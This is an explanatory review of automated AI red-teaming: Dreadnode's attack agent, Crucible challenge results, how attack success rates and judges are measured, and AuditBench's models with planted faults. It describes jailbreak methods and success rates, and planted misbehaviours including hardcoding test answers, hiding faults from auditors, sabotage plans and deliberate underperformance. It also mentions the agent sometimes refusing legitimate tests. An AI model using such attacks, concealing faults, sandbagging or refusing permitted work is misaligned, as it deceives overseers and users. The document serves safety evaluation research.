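The agent from the security company Dreadnode does the jobs that garak and PyRIT leave to their operators. General-purpose language models run it, using a catalogue of mostly published methods, whereas GPT-Red depends on a specially trained attacker. In May 2026 its developers, Dheekonda and colleagues, wrote that it cuts the time for red-teaming from weeks to hours.

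### From a sentence to a report

Suppose someone testing the online shop's assistant types, "Find out whether it will give away the dummy customer's address." The agent picks an attack method, perhaps Crescendo, and adds transforms, such as one that wraps each message in role play. It also picks a scorer to act as the judge, such as one that looks for leaked personal data. It can choose from 45 attacks, 450 transforms and more than 130 scorers. The agent then writes a Python script that combines its choices, runs it and collects the results. A separate attacker model writes the messages.

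The operator might then ask the agent to try a longer conversation because single-message attacks failed. The agent retains the target and the goal, so the operator needn't repeat them. Each finding comes with a score from 0 to 1, a severity rating and labels from published lists of risks, and the operator can export a report for managers. The scripts remain available, so the shop could rerun a test after an update without the agent.

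The catalogue also includes attacks on older kinds of machine learning, such as altering a picture until a classifier mislabels it. It has grown since the paper, and *AI Red Teaming*, part of Dreadnode's current documentation, lists more than 100 attacks, 600 transforms and 140 scorers.

How much the agent plans depends on the instruction. In the paper's worked example, the operator names the attack, the target and the number of rounds, so the agent does little more than write the script. An operator can also state only a goal and ask the agent for a recommendation. Dheekonda and colleagues have not tested whether the agent's choices are as good as an expert's.

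The shop would probably need more than a sentence to get started. In the paper's case study, the agent attacked a bare model on a public hosting service. A product with its own interface needs a custom connection, which users set up with Dreadnode's programming tools, according to the company's documentation.

### Three hours with Llama Scout

The case study tested Llama 4 Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. Dheekonda and colleagues gave the agent 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware or a biased job description. The agent used Crescendo, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and a related method called Graph of Attacks with Pruning, each with one of four transforms or none. In about three hours, and without anyone writing code, it ran 674 attacks made up of 7,727 trials, or individual attempts on the model. The 68 goals, three methods and five transform settings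 allow 1,020 combinations, and the paper does not explain how the agent decided which to leave out.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%. According to Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard*, that rate counts every attack with a severity rating of Low or above, and Low means "minimal compliance". The rate drops quickly under stricter definitions, as these figures calculated from the paper's results show.

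| Lowest severity counted as a success | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 573 | 85% |
| Medium | 421 | 62% |
| High | 373 | 55% |
| Critical | 232 | 34% |

The paper also sorts the same attacks by outcome, into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The full and partial jailbreaks add up to 421, the same as the number of findings rated Medium or above, so the 152 Low findings seem to be attacks that the paper lists as refusals. The share of full jailbreaks, 59.5%, measures how often Llama Scout did what the attacker asked.

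Other toolkits have the same problem. Strands Agents, which also offers red-team tests, sets its default threshold at 0.3 but warns users that the resulting success rate includes partial engagement, and suggests 0.7 for counting only substantial failures. Dreadnode's documentation elsewhere defines the success rate as the share of trials that succeed. By that definition, the rate would be about 5% if each full jailbreak took one successful trial.

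The paper's rates for each method are also hard to reconcile with the 85% total, because they are all higher, at 96% for Tree of Attacks with Pruning and 100% for the other two. The same three percentages appear in Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting*, in what looks like an example with only ten goals. They probably describe that smaller run, so they are weak evidence about which method works best.

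Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged them, so any blind spot it has affects both roles. As with EvoSynth, some of the successes may be the judge's mistakes. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the team chose a Kimi model because stricter models decline such work. The planning agent itself sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test. If an operator doesn't notice, the target could appear to have done well in a category that the agent declined to test.

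The operator's job was to describe the goals and review the results. Dreadnode lets a reviewer overrule the judge and then recalculates the success rate, but the paper does not report how many findings anyone checked. At two minutes each, checking all 573 would take about 19 hours. Telling the target's developer is also left to people. Dheekonda said he had not contacted Meta before publishing examples of the model's harmful output.

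### What "weeks to hours" compares

The three hours run from the operator's first instruction to the sorted findings. Dheekonda and colleagues did not have anyone do the same job with PyRIT or garak, so their baseline of weeks is an impression, not a measurement. The impression is well informed, since Dheekonda helped create both PyRIT and Counterfit, but they also have a product to sell.

The two times being compared may not be for the same job either. The case study used only three attack methods and two broad groups of goals. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that a full assessment takes days in the company's own operations, so for that job the claim amounts to "weeks to days".

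Microsoft (2024) had already made almost the same claim for PyRIT, reporting that the tool let its red team generate several thousand prompts for one category of harm and score a Copilot product's responses in "hours instead of weeks". Both claims could be true, because Microsoft was comparing PyRIT with manual work and Dreadnode is comparing its agent with tools like PyRIT. But an agent can't save weeks on any job that PyRIT already does in hours.

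Any time the agent saves has to come mainly from preparation and reporting. The case study averaged 43 trials a minute, but a PyRIT script could presumably match that, because the pace depends largely on how fast the models respond. A beginner might need days to learn PyRIT and write the script, while an expert reusing an earlier script might need minutes. The agent should save the most time on a beginner's first test and the least on a test that a team repeats.

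This would not be hard to measure. Researchers could give the agent and some experienced PyRIT users the same target, goals and number of trials, then compare the hours people worked and the faults that independent reviewers confirmed. Dheekonda expects people to keep an advantage in some areas. He told Help Net Security that skilled testers still do better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent social engineering and new kinds of attack.

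### What the Crucible players did

Dheekonda and colleagues also cite the finding by Mulla and colleagues that players on Crucible, Dreadnode's challenge site, solved 69.5% of challenges when they automated their attempts and 47.6% when they worked by hand. The records cover 400 days from February 2024. The median player made 18 attempts, while one player made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts.

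Few players automated any of their work, though the exact share is unclear. Mulla and colleagues write that 5.2% of users did, but that figure matches the share of player-challenge pairings in which the player automated at least part of the work (347 of about 6,600). Elsewhere, the paper puts the share of users at 3–5%. The 347 is also approximate, because the researchers used language models to identify automated sessions, and one model flagged 881 sessions while another flagged 580.

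Players used only automation in 160 of the 347 cases and solved the challenge in 76.9% of them. In the other 187, they also worked by hand and solved it in 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation. The lower success rate for the combination may not count against that advice, because players who get stuck with one method are the most likely to try another.

Players' choice of challenges could also have distorted the main comparison. Mulla and colleagues suspect that people tend to automate the harder ones. Their results table allows a rough correction. Weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by how often players automated it gives about 48%, almost the same as the original 47.6%. Differences in difficulty therefore explain very little of the 22-point gap, although the gap shrinks to about 17 points without two challenges that nobody solved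 by hand.

Players who can write scripts may also be more skilled, and this explanation is harder to rule out because Mulla and colleagues did not control for skill. They could do so by comparing each player's results on challenges they automated with their results on challenges they did not, although half the players tried no more than two challenges.

Players also made far more attempts when they automated, averaging 472.5 per session compared with 8.0 by hand. This helps a red team because a script can keep trying after a person would get bored. In one challenge, a script extracted a secret from a database guarded by a chatbot on its 614th attempt, with a slight change of wording.

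Players working by hand did better than those using automation on five of the 30 challenges, but mostly by small margins or in comparison with very few automated attempts. On Librarian, another database challenge, 41% succeeded by hand and 25% with automation, but only about four players automated it. There is firmer evidence that automation did better on Puppeteer 3, in which players had to make a model produce a particular phrase. About 34 players automated it, and 72% of them succeeded, compared with 52% of those working by hand.

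The paper reports that players who succeeded by hand were five times as fast as those who used automation, but its medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes suggest they may have been nearly eight times as fast. One player got a model to reveal a secret in 12 attempts by disguising the request as a game. But few people would write a script for a puzzle they can solve in 90 seconds, so the automated solutions come disproportionately from cases that were already taking a long time.

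The paper is less helpful on which tasks suit people. Its abstract recommends automation for systematic searching, but its timings show that people finished such challenges 13 minutes sooner. Automation was 12 minutes faster on challenges that connected the model to other software. The text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for Popcorn, its example of such a challenge, but the table lists no manual solutions for it.

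The players who automated also did not use Dreadnode's planning agent, which came later. At most, the study supports automating attacks, which PyRIT also does. AIRTBench, another study that Dheekonda and colleagues cite, is more relevant. In it, language models attacked 70 challenges on their own, and the best model solved 61%. But several of its authors also wrote the Crucible paper at Dreadnode.

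### Evidence from outside Dreadnode

Dreadnode has a commercial interest in all these results, and the security company CrowdStrike agreed to acquire it in November 2026 (Otto, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*, 2026). Nobody outside the company appears to have published a timed comparison of its agent with human experts, but researchers elsewhere have tested the underlying idea that an agent should choose the attack as it goes along.

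*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) provides the clearest result. It introduces an agent that tries to provoke models into helping with cyberattacks. With up to 256 queries per objective, the agent achieved 84% of its objectives, while Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, a fixed method, achieved 54%. The agent needed 30 queries per objective to achieve half of them, and the fixed method needed 131. Both had the same query limit, so persistence can't explain the difference here, though it might on Crucible.

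*RedCodeAgent* (2025) describes an agent that chooses among tools to attack coding assistants. The agent had the highest success rate of the methods compared and took about as long as the others. It needed four steps or fewer in 91.1% of its successes. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that no single strategy dominated when its agent attacked other agents, which supports having a varied catalogue, though not necessarily one of 450 transforms. In all three cases, the researchers tested an agent they had built themselves. The results make it plausible that choosing attacks adaptively finds more faults, but they don't show how much of an operator's time it saves.

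When an agent does everything else, the operator mainly contributes the wording of the goal. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much wording matters. They wrote 45 versions of a red-teaming instruction, based on five real ones, and gave them to the same attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open models. The attacker used Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, which is also in Dreadnode's catalogue.

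Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instruction included examples and 14.4% when it did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instruction defined the harm and 18.7% when it did not. There were only five original instructions, so other differences between them may account for part of these gaps. Feffer and colleagues varied the precision of the goal more systematically. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the instruction asked for physical harm in general and 5% when it named a specific harm.

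If an operator types one sentence and the agent finds no problems, the result may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the target. Trying several wordings would be a sensible precaution, and an agent that writes its own scripts makes that easy.

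## HarmBench and the comparison of attack success rates

The wording of an instruction and many other choices testers make can change an attack success rate even when the target stays the same. HarmBench is a benchmark, a standard set of tests with rules for scoring them, meant to make those choices the same for everyone. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different set-ups across ten earlier papers on attacks. The papers rarely compared the same methods, so nobody could tell which method worked best.

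One overlooked setting was response length. Earlier tests often counted a response as a success if it lacked certain refusal phrases, and under that check, changing the number of tokens the target model could generate changed success rates by up to 30%.

### What HarmBench fixed

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests. Of these, 200 are standard text requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material and 110 come with an image. The target model can always write up to 512 tokens, and random sampling is switched off so that the same input gets the same response. A classifier built on Llama 2 13B judges the responses to all requests except the copyright ones, which have their own check. Developers may tune an attack or a defence on 100 of the requests but not on the other 410.

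Mazeika and colleagues also specified that an attack succeeds if the target model does what the request asks or clearly tries to, so malicious code counts even if it would not run. This separates a model's willingness to help from its ability. They also looked for requests where a model would provide something a web search would not. In a small check, one of them found answers on Google for at least half of the requests sampled from two older collections, but for none of HarmBench's requests with background material.

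The first results covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and none of the models resisted all the attacks. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model on attacks that kept adapting to it. The attack used in training then succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, but the model improved less against dissimilar attacks. OpenAI had the same difficulty on a far larger scale with GPT-Red.

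### Why its scores are now history

The models in those results are long out of date, and HarmBench scores are of little use for judging current models. Leading models now refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which uses its own prompts, reports violation rates near zero for the best models when no attack is used.

With enough effort, however, attackers can get models to answer most of HarmBench's requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried three attacks on 159 of the requests. The attacks succeeded on 72% to 100% of these within 1,000 attempts per request, though the targets were two older models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. EvoSynth's near-perfect scores in OpenRT were also on HarmBench requests. A score between these extremes depends mostly on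 which attack the testers chose and how long they kept trying.

No single benchmark has replaced HarmBench, and researchers still use its requests in new tests. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes 200 of them in a pool of 875. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) breaks 100 of them into fragments and scatters the fragments through a long text. Two open OpenAI models mostly refused the plain requests but were less safe when they had to piece the requests together. *HarmProfile* (2026) drops the yes-or-no score and examines what models write when they do not refuse.

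### Different goals

Attack success rates from different tests can measure unrelated things. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), an attack succeeds when a majority of three judge models find that the target's answer departs from a text the target was given, so a model could do badly on this test without ever helping a criminal.

Some studies report no attack success rate. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in one open model, while human experts with the same number of queries found 12. The count is useful for comparing search methods, but readers can't convert it into a success rate.

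Tests with the same stated goal may contain very different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests that supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not break it. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% for the political requests and treated this as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but many of the answers may have been harmless.

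### Different numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a comparison in which a newer attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The newer attack sampled 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older attack produced a single response. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

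They then sent Llama 2 7B a set of harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge. A method that gets 50 tries should therefore have to beat the plain request sent 50 times.

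The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that wraps the request in fiction with one that repeatedly rewrites it. With one response for the fiction attack and up to 25 for the rewriting attack, rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When both had at most five, the fiction attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Feng and colleagues found that one attack started with a lower success rate than another but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

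If attack attempts are independent, the formula for repeated garak tests, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

Take a model that fails 0.05% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 1,000 attempts, it fails at least once with probability

1 − 0.9995^1000 ≈ 39%.

If each independent attempt to attack a model has a 0.05% chance of success, one tester could report a 0.05% success rate per attempt and another could report a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Both would be right. After about 6,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches 95%.

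Real attempts are rarely independent, though, partly because scenarios differ in difficulty, so the true figure may be higher or lower. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario in 2,000 and never in the others. The average success rate is still 0.05%, but an attacker who picks one scenario at random and tries it 1,000 times has only a 0.05% chance of success. Many attempts are also near-copies of one trick, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Under HarmBench's rules, sending an identical message 1,000 times is no better than sending it once, because the response never changes.

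Attackers that learn from each refusal, as Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement does, should become more likely to succeed with each attempt. Defenders can respond by blocking suspicious users. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, avoided commercial models partly because sending them harmful material often got accounts suspended.

Feng and colleagues measured how far differences in difficulty distort predictions. They made 100 attempts at each request, calculated each one's success rate and used the formula to predict what share would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The predictions were wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and almost all were too low. A request that failed all 100 times gets an estimated rate of zero, although it might succeed on the 400th try.

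Their own method assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If a share *S*ₙ of requests has succeeded after *n* attempts, the predicted share after a larger number *N* is

1 − (1 − *S*ₙ) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

The testers estimate *α* from the data, and it is small when many requests are very hard. If 60% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and *α* were 0.3, about 80% would succeed within 1,000. If all the requests were equally hard, 99.99% would. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

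### Different judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and judged the responses in three ways. A keyword check counted an attack as successful if the response contained no listed refusal phrase. A classifier trained on people's preferences between answers gave each response a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B scored how specific and convincing each response was, using written criteria from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. The table shows average success rates across the three models, in percent, calculated from the study's results.

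| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks when the keyword check judges the responses and last when the language model does. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that the classifier's procedure had selected from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it gives no help. The classifier scored translation much higher than the language model did and fiction much lower, so neither judge is simply stricter than the other.

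Human labels are needed to show which judge is wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time on the first set. The best judge, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each one. It agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses as successes. JADES's developers had compiled the first set, which may have helped it there, but it also came first on the second. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, did much worse. On the second set, which left out refusals, more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

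*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports far worse results, with four judges performing close to chance. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on one model's responses to direct requests and 58% on another's. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the near-chance figures apply only to hard cases. People labelled 6,642 responses for the second study, all of which another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. By the study's counts, people considered just 1,437 of these harmful, or 22% (its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups).

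An attack that keeps trying until a judge records a success, as EvoSynth does, will find many of these hard cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries looked like the best against a small Gemma model but came last once the researchers allowed for false alarms. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

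### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. Suppose the online shop collects 1,000 responses from its assistant and 50 of them, or 5%, are real failures. The judge catches 90% of the real failures, which is 45, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, which is 47.5 on average. It therefore reports an average of 92.5 failures, a rate of 9.25%, and more than half are false alarms.

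To reverse the calculation, let *x* be the true failure rate, *t* the judge's true-positive rate (the share of real failures it catches) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of other responses it wrongly flags). The reported rate *r* is then

*r* = *tx* + *f*(1 − *x*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*x*.

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For the shop, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. The correction works only if *t* is greater than *f*, that is, if the judge flags real failures at a higher rate than harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler method, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flagged responses that are real failures. This would give the shop 4.5%, because it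 removes the false alarms but does not add back the five failures the judge missed.

The shop would have to estimate *t* and *f* from responses that people have labelled, which makes the corrected rate uncertain. If people had labelled 200 real failures and 200 harmless responses, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate from under 1% to almost 9%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because nearly all the responses are harmless. If the shop has more responses labelled, most of them should therefore be harmless ones.

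False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 4%, about the best that Mu measured, the measured failure rate would be roughly 4% even for a model that never fails. Language-model judges of this kind therefore can't confirm a failure rate of 0.05%, though a check on something concrete, such as whether an address left the system, might be able to.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if it applies one system's error rates to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail 50% of the time, with a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The judge would still report a failure rate of 46% for the first system if it caught 76% of failures and wrongly flagged 16% of other responses, and 60% for the second if it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30%. Correcting each system with its own error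 rates gives 50% for both. Using the first system's error rates for both would put the second at 73%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

Using one set of error rates for all models saves labelling, and Lee and colleagues show that it is sound if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a response is actually a failure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can mislead when the mistakes also depend on which model wrote the response, as they would if a judge favoured its own family. In a test on biology exam questions, the shared correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by *t* − *f*, so a weak judge magnifies it. Fiedler recommends estimating *t* − *f* separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the values differ.

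### What a report must state

One conversation is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but comparing rates takes much more information. Drawing on the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues and of Chouldechova and colleagues, a report should state:

- what counts as a failure, with the requests used and how the testers chose them
- whether the rate is a share of responses or of scenarios, and how the testers averaged it
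- the version of the target, its instructions and settings, and any filters around it
- how many attempts each scenario got, when the attacker stopped, what it could see and how much computing it used
- how often the plain request succeeds with the same number of attempts
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and whether the attacker also used it to improve its attacks
- the judge's error rates for each target and attack, measured against human labels that include responses it passed
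- how much the result changes when the testers repeat the whole experiment

Nguyen and colleagues concede that their study falls short of this. They did not repeat the full experiment or check their language-model judge against independent labels, and some of the attacks used the same model. Testers can seldom fill such gaps afterwards unless they saved every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier ones were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

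## AuditBench and the search for planted faults

An attack success rate counts the failures a tool found but can't show how many the tool missed, because nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has. If Petri finds no lies in 100 conversations with the online shop's assistant, the assistant may be honest, or the audit may have used the wrong questions.

One way round this is to plant a fault and see whether the tool finds it. The shop could train a copy of its assistant to recommend one brand of lamp to anyone who mentions a hotel, then give the copy to testers without telling them about the brand or the hotels. If they find the fault in 6 of 16 attempts, their detection rate for that fault is 37.5%. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study.

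In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model it had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Three of the four found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recall in *AuditBench*. But people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise, which makes it a poor way to compare a dozen tools. A software agent can start afresh every time, so AuditBench combines a set of models containing planted faults with an agent that investigates them.

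### Planting and hiding the faults

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another responds to impossible programming problems by writing the answers needed to pass the tests directly into its code.

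AuditBench instilled each behaviour in two ways. One set of models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other trained on 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaved this way. Many of these models admitted the fault when asked. According to the March 2026 announcement of AuditBench, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on 9%.

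A model that was really hiding something would presumably be less forthcoming, so the researchers trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. They had an automated red-teamer extract confessions and a language model rewrite them as innocent replies. In the milder method, the models learned to imitate the rewritten replies. The stricter method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised the original confessions and cut the confession rate to between 1% and 2%. All the combinations together make 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

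### How the agent investigates

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Its instructions tell it that the target has a planted fault, but not which one. In all 13 configurations, it can chat with the target and add to the target's system prompt. In 12 of them, it also has one other kind of tool.

The agent keeps a log of its hypotheses and writes up each suspected fault with its likely trigger and the evidence. Once it has generated 25,000 tokens, it has to cut its suspicions to ten at most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the list with a description of the real fault. The investigation succeeds if any one of the guesses captures the core of the fault, and a vague guess such as "the model is biased" does not count. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each configuration, which makes

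56 models × 13 configurations × 16 runs = 11,648 investigations.

### Which tools helped

The announcement reported a success rate of about 37% with conversation alone and over 50% with the two best tools. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a bug in the data for the stricter training. On average, 11.2% of the examples had taught models to write the user's next message, so some models finished a reply and then continued writing as the user. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. These are some of the corrected rates, in percent.

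| What the agent had besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any one of these three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of plain text outside any chat. In user sampling, the target writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. None of the three improved on conversation until a helper model took over writing the prompts. The helper writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them on the target and returns the results to the agent.

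The rate for text completion, 58% overall, varied widely with the training data. It was above 82% on the models trained on documents, which had been trained to produce exactly this kind of writing, and works out at about 31% on those trained on conversations. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then under the stricter method, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

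Petri's low score is weak evidence of how it performs when users run it normally. The agent received results from an early version with its standard seeds, which mostly offered chances for sabotage, and few of the 14 faults involved sabotage. Petri did help with one of the 14, a tendency to defer to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's results and 17 of 64 without.

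### The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers

One planted fault makes a model give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. An agent that chats with this model sees nothing odd unless it claims to work at Anthropic, which it rarely does.

User sampling gets around this problem. When the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because its training data was full of such people. In response, the agent posed as staff from several AI companies and compared the replies. With the helper model, the agent identified the fault in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. Both versions had undergone the milder training against confession.

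The tool worked by making the target leak its training data. That is a legitimate way to find a fault, but it probably works best when someone has trained the fault in with thousands of examples on a single theme. A fault that arose as a side effect of ordinary training might not be evident from the leaked data.

### Tools that read a model's internals

Five of the tools read or alter the target's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, breaks the activations into features with labels such as "AI governance". An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Steering adds a pattern to the activations, such as one associated with honest answers.

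These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models that had undergone the stricter training. Their best case was a model that expresses scepticism about regulating AI. In one version, the agent found the fault in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Even there, text completion and prefilling with a helper model, which don't need access to activations, each found it in 15 runs.

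The internal tools held up no better than the others, even though the training against confession had targeted only what the models wrote. In the online discussion of *AuditBench*, one reader called this a meaningful setback for this kind of auditing. Another replied that it is evidence mainly against the best current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible. The second reading fits the evidence better, because the main results come from one base model and a handful of tools.

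### From evidence to conclusions

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They told a judge what the planted fault was, showed it each tool's output, and asked whether the output pointed towards the fault. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, and the researchers give three reasons for this.

Agents often neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

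Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool, and half of the agents with summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

Finally, an agent could have good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in the model that hardcodes test answers, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly peppy during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. The judge could recognise clues more easily because it already knew the answer.

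In the saboteur trial by Treutlein and colleagues, too, the software's summary left out evidence it had already found. Samuel Bowman, the human reviewer, also missed some evidence. One saboteur model wrote out a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's work when it was given the start of a sentence to finish outside its usual role as an assistant. Text completion, later the best tool on AuditBench, relies on the same weakness.

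A more capable agent might close part of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that such agents may depend less on a helper model.

### Are ten guesses too many?

A list of ten guesses can count as a success even if nine of them are wrong. If every list were full and contained at most one right answer, a 58% success rate would mean 58 correct guesses in 1,000. The other 942 would be false leads, except for any that described real faults Llama already had.

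Some guesses could also succeed by luck. Flattery and deference to users are familiar faults in chatbots, so an agent might list them with little evidence. An agent that knew AuditBench's 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 10/14 ≈ 71% of the time, more often than with any of the tools. Haiku 4.5 came out before AuditBench, but newer models' training data may include information about it. Testers could measure this effect by asking an agent for ten guesses before it contacts the target.

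The comparison between tools is more reliable than the rates, because the agent had ten guesses with every tool. A long list of guesses also makes some sense before a release, when people can check ten leads and missing the fault would be worse than wasting a few hours.

A more serious limitation is that every AuditBench model has a planted fault and the agent knows it. The benchmark estimates how often the agent finds a fault, but not how often it would report one in a sound model. The shop's testers would need both figures. Treutlein and colleagues' trial included two harmless models. Bowman put the chance that they were saboteurs below 50%, compared with over 97% for the real saboteurs, but two models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

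### Newer tools

In April 2026, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues reported a higher score on AuditBench in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained about 600 variants of Llama to have known habits, then trained one small add-on that makes any variant describe its habit. With this add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads activations. These figures seem to predate the retraining of the AuditBench models. Text completion scores 58% on the corrected models, so it is unclear whether the add-on is still ahead.

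Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose for an exercise. Ten detection methods had failed to expose such models reliably. With the add-on, the two models reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not underperform on purpose. The difference is a useful warning sign but far from proof, and the add-on did not identify exactly what the two models were doing.

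The add-on works less well when the model already has the fault before the add-on is built. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests with two AuditBench faults, the model reported such a fault in 8–10% of responses, compared with 22–26% when the fault was added later. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes another approach and compares a model with a reference version, but auditors of a natural fault may have no clean version to use.

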